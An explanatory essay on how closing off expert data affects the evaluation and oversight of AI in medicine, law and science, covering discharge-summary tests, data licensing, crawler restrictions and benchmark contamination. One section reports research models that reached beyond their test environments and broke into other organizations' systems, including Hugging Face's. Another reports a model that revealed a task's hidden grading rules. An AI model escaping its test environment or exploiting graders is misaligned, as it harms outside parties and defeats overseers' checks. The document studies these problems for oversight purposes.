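# How closing off expert data affects the evaluation and oversight of AI in medicine, law and science

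## What expert data is and what evaluators use it for

Hospitals, law firms and laboratories now give AI systems work that used to take a trained professional, such as drafting a letter about a patient, reviewing a contract or proposing an experiment. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply. The output usually reads well, and someone without professional training cannot tell good work from bad by looking at it. To assess its quality, an evaluator needs real cases to test the system on, qualified people to judge the results, and reliable reference answers.

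Expert data consists of records of professional practice, and the judgments and reference answers that qualified people produce. Much of it is subject to closure, meaning any limit on who may use data, whether through law, contract, price, a technical block or secrecy. There are often good reasons for closure, above all patient privacy. But it also restricts independent evaluators, who neither build nor sell the system they test and whose findings other people have most reason to believe.

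### Records, judgments and outcomes

Records of practice are what professionals produce in their work, such as patient notes, client memos and laboratory results. They exist whether or not anyone plans to test an AI system.

Expert judgments, such as ratings, corrections and rubrics, exist only when someone asks for them. A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts, for scoring an open-ended answer. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test models, scores answers with rubrics. Each criterion describes one thing a good or bad answer would contain and carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

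Outcomes are the events that settle who was right, such as a biopsy result, a court's ruling or an experiment that works. They are often the best evidence and the hardest to get, because they come late and someone else frequently holds the records.

Evaluators use the term "ground truth" for the reference answer or outcome against which they check an AI system's answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats it as a synonym for "reference standard". The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines that as the best available method for establishing the true state of the thing under examination, so it can still be wrong. In practice, the method is often agreement among a group of experts. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of bone marrow samples, in which trained pathologists classify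 cells differently enough to change some diagnoses. A model that scores 94% against their labels may be right about the patient more or less often than that.

An evaluation set combines these materials. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form as a collection of inputs, the desired output for each, and a metric that turns the comparison between desired and actual outputs into a number.

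### A hospital tests a discharge-summary tool

Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. One patient, a 71-year-old woman, was admitted with a bleeding ulcer, and ward staff stopped her blood thinner. On the morning she went home, her physician decided she should restart it after two weeks and recorded this only in the discharge summary.

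The hospital starts by choosing cases, and for that it needs past admissions with all their notes. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, drew 30 patients at random at Stanford, limiting the pool to stays of two to 14 days so that the cases were reasonably complex. Even with full access, the chosen cases may not be representative. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, worked inside a Dutch academic hospital that discharged 1,065 patients in their study week. Only 300 had a finalised physician's letter, and 292 were included in the test. The team could not compare these patients with the rest, so it could not rule out that some departments were over-represented.

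An evaluator with no records has to use invented patients (synthetic data) or old public collections. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, questions whether synthetic data can replace human data in validation studies in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). Test questions or answers from old public collections may already be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, which inflates the model's score.

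The physician's own letter makes a poor reference answer, though it is the obvious candidate. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records open to credentialed researchers. They split the physicians' summaries into 33,522 single facts, looked for each one in the earlier notes, and found support for 18.8% of them. A language model did the sorting, so the exact share might differ with another model. The other facts aren't necessarily wrong. They may come from a conversation, the physician's synthesis of the case, or a decision made on the day of discharge, such as the restart date for the blood thinner.

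The tool is given only the notes, so a test that compares its draft with the letter will penalize it as much for omitting the restart date, which was not in the notes, as for omitting the ulcer, which was on every page of them. Even a draft containing every fact supported by the notes would cover less than a fifth of the average reference. An evaluator needs both the notes and the letter to distinguish facts the tool missed from facts it was never given.

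Grolleau's team used a less laborious method, in which senior physicians picked three facts per case that any good summary must include. The resulting questions are clear but cover nothing beyond those three facts. The physicians also picked the facts from the original letter, so they could have included something like the restart date.

Someone then has to score the drafts. In the Dutch study, two clinicians rated each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing which ones the AI tool had written. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the tool and the physicians, though the tool did worse on completeness. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's in routine use. They reported no invented facts, but this finding deserves some caution because Mehri and colleagues state that the reviewers worked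 without the full patient record. Without it, a clinician can spot something implausible but has little chance of catching a wrong dose that looks normal.

Scoring also depends on who does it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted emergency department notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five deleted the passage and the least experienced left it in. Evaluators also need to judge how serious errors are, since some matter far more than others. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reviewers rated potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7 across 100 hospital stays. The AI narratives averaged 0.84, compared with 0.36 for the physicians'.

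All this uses up expert hours quickly. To build a trustworthy standard for 60 summaries of 30 patients, Grolleau and colleagues had seven physicians each check three facts per summary, for a total of 1,260 judgments. The researchers consider expert review too slow and expensive for routine checking. Speed and lower cost are the main appeal of an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers in place of a human expert.

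The experts will not all agree. One reviewer in the invented hospital calls the missing restart date dangerous, while another thinks the woman's own doctor would ask about it anyway. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a similar disagreement during the 2025 pilot of Stanford's own drafting tool. A physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics and that the tablets the patient was now taking were preventive, for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers then decided that the summary posed no risk.

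How much experts disagree varies with the task. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed outright on 65.2%. Adjudication settled another 28.6%, and the researchers dropped the remaining 6.2%. In three quarters of the adjudicated cases, the two answers were equivalent or the difference was clinically insignificant. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion was used as the reference.

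The same paper recommends that clinicians score without seeing one another's ratings, and that evaluators decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. It also distinguishes disagreements about fact from disagreements about judgment. If reviewers disagree about whether the draft mentions the blood thinner, one of them has made a mistake. But competent physicians can differ on whether the draft is complete enough, and that disagreement is worth preserving. A hospital that can afford only one reviewer has no second rating to compare, so it cannot tell whether a low score reflects a fault in the tool or a habit of the reviewer.

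Testing continues after a hospital starts using the tool, because patients and documentation habits change and the vendor may replace the underlying model. A change in the data reaching a deployed system, which the FDA calls data drift, can degrade a tool that passed every earlier test. The natural way to detect this is to look at what clinicians correct in the tool's drafts. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) report in *Actionable Feedback* that real edits of this kind are not publicly available. They had ties to Abridge AI, which sells documentation software, and could study a proprietary set of 30,000 patient encounters. For other researchers, they built a partly artificial substitute based on MIMIC-III.

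Evaluators need the original notes to interpret the edits. The team estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no basis in what the model had been given. The physician who types the restart date into a draft is adding something she knows, so an evaluator who counted her edit as a correction would overstate the tool's error rate. Knowing the patient's outcome would help, but if the restart date is left out of the final letter and the woman later has a stroke, she may well go to a different hospital, which will have a record of the stroke but no copy of the draft.

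### How data gets closed, and to whom

The limits on all this material take several forms:

- Law. Privacy rules restrict the sharing of patient notes, and attorney–client privilege protects much of what lawyers write for clients.
- Contract. A licence or data access agreement names who may use the records and for what.
- Price. Nobody forbids the test, but the evaluator cannot pay for the experts. Guha and colleagues put an hour of a general crowdworker's time at $15 to $30, while a lawyer can charge upwards of $1,000.
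- Technical blocks. A record system may offer no way to export notes in bulk, or a website may turn away automated collection.
- Secrecy. The holder simply does not disclose the data, and sometimes does not disclose that it exists.

One project can face several of these restrictions at once. The Dutch researchers will not share the patients' summaries because of confidentiality and data protection. They cannot share the exact instructions given to the model because the software vendor owns them. Others may be able to get the evaluation scores on request if a committee approves and they complete a data access agreement.

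The effect of closing off data depends heavily on whether it shuts out the people who train models or the people who test them. Without access to records, developers may build a worse tool, and evaluators can mistake a bad tool for a good one. The same restriction often shuts out both groups, but it doesn't have to. In the Abridge study, people working with a company that builds such tools could use the clinicians' edits, but outside testers could not. With a private test set, the evaluator has the items and keeps them from the public and from AI developers. The quantities of data also differ. Jeong and colleagues drew on 30,000 encounters to learn how clinicians edit, whereas the Stanford and Dutch evaluations used 30 patients and 292 pairs of letters. A rule against bulk copying for training could therefore still allow small supervised tests, if its writers treat the two uses separately.

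### From evaluation to oversight

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and being able to correct, restrict or withdraw it. The IMDRF draft covers both, since the regulators want users to be able to override or interrupt a device and want monitoring after launch to detect declining performance and unexpected kinds of failure. When a system fails, a regulator can order changes, a hospital can switch it off and a court can award damages, but only if someone can detect the failure.

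*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used an AI aid built into their electronic records. A panel of trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 of those records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8%. The clinicians had let 67 of these recommendations into the final notes. Without both the records and the training to read them, the panel could not have given the clinics a figure to act on.

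For discharge summaries, the hospital has to do much of this work. Mehri and colleagues note that the tool they tested does not count as a medical device under current European rules, because it supports documentation and does not make diagnoses. They also could not choose the model or change its instructions. Stanford had more control while it ran its own tool, but it switched that tool off in April 2026 ahead of a similar product from its records supplier. Its researchers now plan a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

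There are four main views of how closure affects this kind of checking. One is that it weakens oversight by depriving independent evaluators of data they need. Another is that secrecy keeps tests valid, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. A third is that hired experts and AI judges can supply most of what closed records would have provided. The fourth is that trusted access, which lets approved parties use data under set conditions, allows evaluators to test on closed data without anyone releasing it.

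## The case that closing expert data weakens oversight

A developer and an independent evaluator may want the same hospital records, but the developer usually has more money and more ways of getting them. The case against closure builds on that inequality:

1. Evaluators cannot find many of the failures that matter in a specialized field without expert data from that field.
2. Closure makes expert data more expensive for anyone who does not already hold it, and sometimes unobtainable at any price.
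3. Developers can buy expert data, or they already hold it because their customers' work passes through their products. Independent evaluators usually have neither option.
4. Developers therefore learn of more failures than anyone else.
5. Developers also have the least reason to publish those failures, which can cost them sales and bring lawsuits.

If all five premises hold, knowledge of failures accumulates in the companies least inclined to share it, and the people responsible for oversight can't get it. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A developer could test its discharge-summary tool honestly and fix most of the problems it found, but a hospital choosing between that tool and a competitor's would still know little about either beyond what the vendors chose to tell it.

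The argument is stronger in fields that rely more on expert data for checking. Mathematics needs very little. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and produced machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes without access to the model. In medicine, an evaluator needs a patient's records and a physician to judge whether her discharge summary should have told her when to restart her blood thinner, because no program can check this the way it can check a proof.

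### Why sharing would be cheap

Expert data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for others. An hour that a physician spends on one case can't be spent on another, but once she writes down a reference answer, any number of evaluators can use it.

Suppose an evaluation set has 500 cases, and three experts each spend half an hour on every case to settle the reference answer. That takes 750 hours, which costs $112,500 at $150 an hour. Ten evaluators who each build such a set spend $1,125,000 in total. If they split the cost of one shared set, each pays $11,250. With lawyers at $1,000 an hour, one set would cost $750,000, or $75,000 per evaluator if ten share it.

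The duplicated work would have some value, because ten separate sets would draw on different hospitals, and a mistake in one might show up against the others. The example also overstates the savings from sharing, because it covers only the reference answers. Experts still have to score what each new system writes. If three experts each spend ten minutes per case, scoring adds 250 hours, or $37,500, for every system tested, and evaluators who test different systems cannot split that bill. Each then pays $48,750 with a shared set and $150,000 without one, so sharing saves about two thirds of the cost instead of nine tenths. That is still a large saving for a university group or a small regulator.

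*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) cites work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on the conflict this creates between private incentives and social efficiency. Other people could use the data at almost no extra cost, but the owner may earn more by keeping them out. The paper adds that data can become rival in practice, for instance through contamination. It is also unclear who would pay the first $112,500 if the other nine evaluators could wait and copy the result.

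### What developers can buy

The same paper contains evidence that developers do buy expert data. It lists 24 AI data deals and settlements from 2020 to 2025. Most involve news, music or images, but several concern professional or scientific material.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus | Drug companies and AI firms | Anonymized patient and genomic data | $200 million over three years |
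| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Perplexity | Scientific content | $23 million |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Academic journals and textbooks | About $10 million |
| Chegg | Unnamed AI companies | Questions with expert-written answers | $11 million in the first half of 2025 |
| Mercor | Several AI labs | New work commissioned from experts | $450 million a year in revenue |

Mercor's figure is the company's annualized revenue, not the price of a single contract. The other four figures are for licences, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record none of them as exclusive. The reported terms therefore don't stop Wiley or Tempus from also selling to an evaluator. The obstacle is price, since the Tempus figure is almost 1,800 times the cost of the 500-case set above.

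An evaluator might need only a few hundred of Tempus's records, but small purchases are awkward in this market. Buyers and sellers mostly negotiate deals one at a time, and a small licence can take nearly as much legal work as a large one. Sellers also face what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox: a buyer cannot judge the quality of data without examining it, and anyone who examines it can copy it. This is a particular problem for evaluators, who need to see the wider pool of records to know whether those on offer are typical or just the tidiest.

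The list is limited evidence. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled it from announcements, company filings and press reports, and they note that most transactions stay private. The buyers also mainly wanted the data for training. But a developer that has bought patient records for training can hold some back for testing, which an outsider without the licence cannot do. Some developers also get expert data without a separate purchase. For example, researchers with ties to Abridge could study patient encounters.

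The third premise, however, leaves out hospitals and law firms, which hold far more records of practice than most developers do and have their own reasons for wanting to know when a tool fails. The Dutch and Stanford tests of discharge summaries came from inside hospitals, and the researchers published them. But a single hospital doesn't have other hospitals' cases, and it usually has no reason to test products it isn't thinking of buying. Law firms are in the same position, and few test results for legal AI are public. So it would be more accurate to say that knowledge of failures is split between developers and their customers, and that independent evaluators get whatever either group decides to release.

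### Restrictions on the open web

Most of the numbers on closure are about websites, because anyone can look up a site's rules. Owners can close a site without any change in copyright law by putting up a paywall, limiting automated access or threatening to sue. Their motive to do so grows when AI summaries answer readers' questions without a visit to the site.

The best-known count is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective. It covered websites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text used to train language models. The sample combined the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each collection, about 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, with 10,000 domains chosen at random. The audit used monthly copies of each site's terms of service and robots.txt file from January 2016 to April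 2024, taken from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A robots.txt file lists which crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, may visit which parts of a site, but compliance is voluntary.

The team measured closure in tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up training text. It counted a token as restricted if its source site's robots.txt file completely barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study. Across the three collections, the restricted share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The jump came just after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could use to refuse AI training. Terms of service restricted 45% to 55% of all tokens, although most crawlers ignored those terms.

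Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2% to 4% of tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Later researchers have mostly counted sites instead of tokens, so their figures don't show whether the forecast was right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most-visited websites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, barred OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a more recent page from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, reports that 38.1% of about 500 news publishers bar GPTBot, while about half bar no AI crawler. Growth in restrictions seems to have slowed after an initial surge, according to an earlier study described in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and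 GEO* (2026). That study also found a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers in.

These counts are weaker evidence about expert data than they may seem, because news sites account for much of the increase. In the 2024 audit, academic sites supplied only about 3% of the text in each collection and government sites less than 1%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.0% of education sites barred GPTBot, compared with 34.2% of news outlets. Universities and public agencies don't usually depend on page views for income, so they have less to gain from blocking crawlers. Patient notes and client memos were never on the open web, so new robots.txt rules don't affect evaluators' access to them.

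The damage to training data is hard to see so far, even for educational material. Many training collections derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in one of these, a collection of educational text called FineWeb-Edu, over 20% of the text gathered before 2024 came from sites that now bar the archive's crawler from those pages. But when they scored samples of the broader FineWeb collection for educational quality, they found that the share of good material had risen slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

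Research repositories, where universities post papers and data, are a more relevant case. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories. According to Knowledgespeak, 66 institutions replied, and over 90% of them were encountering AI bots regularly, often more than once a week. Many reported disruption to their services. Some repositories responded by restricting all machine access, which also shut out scholarly indexes and other legitimate services. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory quotes Shearer and Walk's conclusion that the defences were also getting in the way of individual human readers. The survey is small, and institutions with a bot problem may have been more likely to answer it, but it shows how repositories committed to openness can unintentionally shut people out of scientific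 material.

### Failures that outsiders cannot confirm

Research on general-purpose models supports the idea that knowledge collects inside AI companies. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, Holz (2026) argues that the most important findings about the most advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, because test results for unreleased models largely stay inside the labs. As an example, Holz cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that outside the labs "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

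That slightly overstates the case. In one incident, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, and that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to one of its own tests. Hugging Face could see the break-in because it had records of its own systems, but it was OpenAI that linked the attack to a model under test. A hospital is in a similar position when it treats a stroke but never sees the AI draft that contributed to it.

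Holz's editorial is about access to models and test results, so it supports the argument about expert data only by analogy. Opening patient records would not have revealed these incidents. The disclosures also show that developers sometimes publish their failures, and OpenAI has gone further in health by releasing HealthBench for others to use. But an outsider who reads a company's account of three failures can't tell whether there were more. To find out, someone has to run a separate test, which in medicine or law requires expert data.

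### Whether the rules make an exception for testing

Most of the restrictions described so far target training. A rule could in principle bar training and still allow small tests, but the standard tools give data owners almost no way to write one.

Robots.txt rules apply to particular crawlers, not to particular uses of the data. A site owner could admit an evaluator's crawler by name, but only if they knew about it. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, 64.1% of the files contained only rules that applied to every crawler. Longpre and colleagues found that many owners, faced with a growing list of AI crawlers, had barred all of them. Others had barred non-profit archives to stop developers from getting their pages second-hand. In the IPTC count, more news publishers bar Common Crawl (41.3%) than OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues describe academic and non-commercial users as "secondary victims"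 of a dispute between publishers and AI companies.

Some newer signals do refer to uses. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, lets site owners add a line to robots.txt to allow or refuse search, AI input and AI training separately, but there is no option for testing. An evaluator who gives a model an article and checks its summary is arguably supplying AI input, so an owner who refused AI input would probably have refused the test too, perhaps without thinking about it.

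Terms of service can be more precise, since lawyers write them in ordinary language. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) sorts websites' terms by the uses they permit and by their stance on scraping, the automated copying of pages. Some sites allow personal, non-commercial or research use, which should cover a university team but might not cover a company that charges hospitals for audits. Others prohibit scraping, AI or both for any content, and a general ban on AI has no exception for testing. Longpre and colleagues also found that sites with non-commercial terms often had restrictive robots.txt files, so a researcher whose use is allowed under the terms could still face a robots.txt restriction.

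A copyright exception may not protect the evaluator either. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright and AI training, discusses *Ryanair v. PR Aviation*, a 2015 case in which the court held that a database owner could enforce a contractual ban on scraping even if copyright did not protect the database. Japanese law broadly permits copying for information analysis but, according to the paper, does not excuse a developer from liability for breaking a contract. The paper is about developers, but the same reasoning would apply to an evaluator who had accepted the same terms.

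Private data licences are harder to assess, because few are public. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record price, exclusivity and whether the original creators get paid, but not whether the buyer may let someone else test on the data. A licence normally gives rights only to the parties who sign it, so an outsider would need express permission. Licensing deals can also make access more uneven. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of other companies, and attribute this to licensing agreements.

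Crawler rules are only a minor obstacle to a small test, because a person can open 500 public pages in a browser. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 24.8% of reputable news sites appeared to actively block Anthropic's ClaudeBot instead of relying on robots.txt, but the sites identified the crawler by its name, so a human reader would not be affected. Evaluators have more trouble when they need a large archive, for instance to check whether their test questions had already appeared online. For the material that matters most in medicine and law, the barriers are privacy law, professional secrecy and price, and changing robots.txt would not remove them.

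Longpre and colleagues recommend replacing rules about who may crawl a site with rules about how people may use its content. Testing could be one of the listed uses, but owners would have some reason to hesitate, because an evaluator has to send the material to the developer's servers if the model runs there. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a page whose owner has refused training can still end up in training data if it appears in a user's chat and the provider trains on chats. Test cases could enter training data the same way, so an owner who allowed testing would be relying on the developer not to keep them.

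## The case that test data should stay secret

Anyone can train on a published test, and a developer may do so without meaning to. People who favour secrecy argue that a published test soon enters training data, and that a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. They conclude that keeping test data secret can protect evaluation.

### How a test leaks

Suppose researchers write 1,000 medical questions with reference answers and post them online for other evaluators. Other groups copy the questions into code repositories and quote them in papers, and a developer's crawler collects some of the copies. The developer may search its training data for known test questions and remove them, but *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) points out that searches for matching text miss paraphrased copies. The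 developer's model then trains on some of the questions and their answers. When an evaluator later asks one of those questions, the model can recall the answer instead of working it out.

Some questions are online before anyone puts them in a test. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, draws on practice tests for the US medical licensing exams, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024).

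Leaked questions can raise a model's score. Suppose the model would answer 70% of unseen questions correctly, and 200 of the test's 1,000 questions have leaked. If it gets all 200 of those right and 560 of the other 800, its reported score is 76%. In general, if true accuracy is *a* and the leaked share is *L*, the reported score is *a* + *L*(1 − *a*).

The inflation, *L*(1 − *a*), is larger for weaker models because they have more wrong answers to replace. The same leak would lift a model from 50% to 60%. A clean model with a true accuracy of 74% would rank below the contaminated model that scores 76% but has a true accuracy of 70%. An evaluator who knew which 200 questions had leaked could drop them and recover the true figure, but developers rarely let outsiders search their training data.

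In the worst case, a model perfectly recalls the test answers it has seen. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out from the task. Singh trained pairs of copies of two models, giving one copy in each pair the facts for half the tasks and the other copy the facts for the rest. Every task could then be given to a copy that had seen its answer and a copy that had not.

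Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points over a baseline of about 25%, the level expected from guessing. This was a small part of the possible gain, even though the training data repeated each fact 32 times. The size of the effect depends on how Singh trained and ran the models, so it isn't an estimate for commercial systems. But the gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh changed their structure, so rewording the questions isn't enough to remove the effect of a leak.

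### Why test data wear out

Expert data are non-rival when used for training, meaning that one developer's use leaves no less for others. But a test item is useful only while the models under test have not seen it, so one developer who trains on it can spoil it for every evaluator.

Evaluators can share a test without using it up, but each one who holds it could leak it. The ten evaluators shared one 500-case set instead of paying $112,500 each for their own. If each has a 5% chance of leaking the cases in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, and a leak would spoil the test for all ten. With ten separate sets, a leak would spoil only one.

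*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how exposure also makes a question worse at separating strong models from weak ones. An old test's useful information therefore comes increasingly from the few hard questions that have not leaked. In a specialized field, those are probably the questions that took experts longest to write.

Secrecy can help even if nothing leaks. A vendor who knew that a hospital would check only medication changes could perfect those and neglect follow-up appointments. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, draw on economic models of this problem. In one, the person setting the rewards names two possible ways of weighting performance and picks one at random, so the other side has to work on everything that either would reward. This can work better than the best fully disclosed scheme if the other side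 dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the person setting the rewards does.

A private test set blocks only one route to an inflated score, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out. An AI agent with web access may find an answer during the test. A developer can also train on large numbers of similar questions without seeing the real ones. Unless cryptography hides the questions, they can leak through the developer's servers.

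### The gap between public and fresh tests

Evaluators usually look for contamination by comparing a model's score on a public test with its score on a fresh version. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems designed to match the public set GSM8K. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

Newer models show gaps too. MaxxBench takes 89 public programming tasks and changes their requirements or starting code. In a rerun described in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

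These gaps don't measure contamination alone. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that a fresh question can be slightly harder, easier or less natural than the one it replaces. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing the items in HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, lowered even uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points. The comparison can also miss contamination, because a model that has memorized the right answer option will still pick it if the rewritten question keeps the same options.

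Word-for-word reproduction is stronger evidence that a model has trained on a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an experiment on four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE 5.5 Flash, from Baidu, went on to produce other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. Its copy of one HumanEval problem included the original's typo, "examble". A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

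The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved the model from first place to last. This correction is too harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. In the example above, a model whose true accuracy is 70% would score 56%. However, the detection method catches only the questions a model writes out, so some contamination may remain in the corrected scores.

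Grading rules can also leak. One task for programming agents asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden grading code checks. An automatic judge found signs of such hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous Kimi model.

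Contamination distorts rankings less if all the models have it. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of four tests. The rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.997, and none of the models moved more than three places. Their method could detect uneven contamination, since a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the paraphrased version. But the 47 models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, so the result doesn't rule out the uneven leaks found in the four newer base models.

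*GIM* (2026) provides some more recent evidence against large effects from making test data public. Across 47 model configurations, scores on the public and private halves of its test correlated at about 0.97, and no model's score stood out as inflated on the public half. But the test was new, so the public half had probably had little time to spread.

If a test overstates the accuracy of two discharge-summary tools equally, a hospital can still use it to choose between them. But to decide whether either tool is safe enough to use, the hospital needs to know the actual error rate. Regulators face the same problem when they set a minimum standard.

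Most of these measurements concern programming, mathematics or general knowledge. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes newly generated questions on corporate and personal finance. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess a missing answer option, which can be easier if a model has memorized the question. All three succeeded far less often on the new questions than on existing public tests. The researchers suspect that patterns in some questions also help models guess, so the test may not measure memorization alone.

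### Sealed exams and hybrid tests

Cruz and Aji propose keeping a test secret only until everyone has taken it. Their model is the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organizers keep the problems confidential until the contest. An exam for language models would work as follows:

1. The organizers publish the rules, including the input format, time limits and scoring method, but not the kinds of task.
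2. Outside contributors propose tasks, and a small committee locks the chosen ones in an encrypted file. It publishes the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed them.
3. Developers submit a fixed version of their model before they see any task.
4. The organizers run every model with the same software and settings.
5. They publish the scores, followed by the tasks and scoring code, so that others can check the results.

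The third step is meant to stop developers from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best, which secret questions alone do not prevent. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta did this with 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. In a sealed exam, a developer could still try many versions in private, but would have to choose one without knowing how it did on the real tasks.

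Cruz and Aji had not run such an exam when they proposed it, and they concede that it would work less well for models that developers will not hand over. The organizers would have to test those models on the developer's own servers and trust that the version had not changed. Cruz and Aji suggest reporting these results separately, with a lower level of assurance.

The exam would also use up expert data quickly. Each sealed version of the 500-case set would cost another $112,500 for reference answers, because a set can't serve as a secret test once it is published. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test that gives an idea of the labour. To test only four AI systems, the organizers solicited new problems from mathematicians and paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days to review the answers.

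Replacing a few questions at a time is cheaper. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes retiring a fixed share of items in each round and releasing them for audit. Replacing a fifth of the 500 cases every year would cost $22,500 for new reference answers, but a case could then stay secret for five years. An error in its reference answer could distort scores for all that time before outsiders could notice it.

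*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) suggests publishing tests in a form that evaluators can use but models cannot learn from. If that worked reliably, much of the case for secrecy would disappear, but for now the paper offers it only as a direction for research.

Truong and colleagues would instead divide each test into content, which stays private, and design, which the owner publishes. Content includes the questions, the reference answers, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches and the formula for the total score. Design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The owner of the SAT, a US college admissions test, already does roughly this. It keeps live questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

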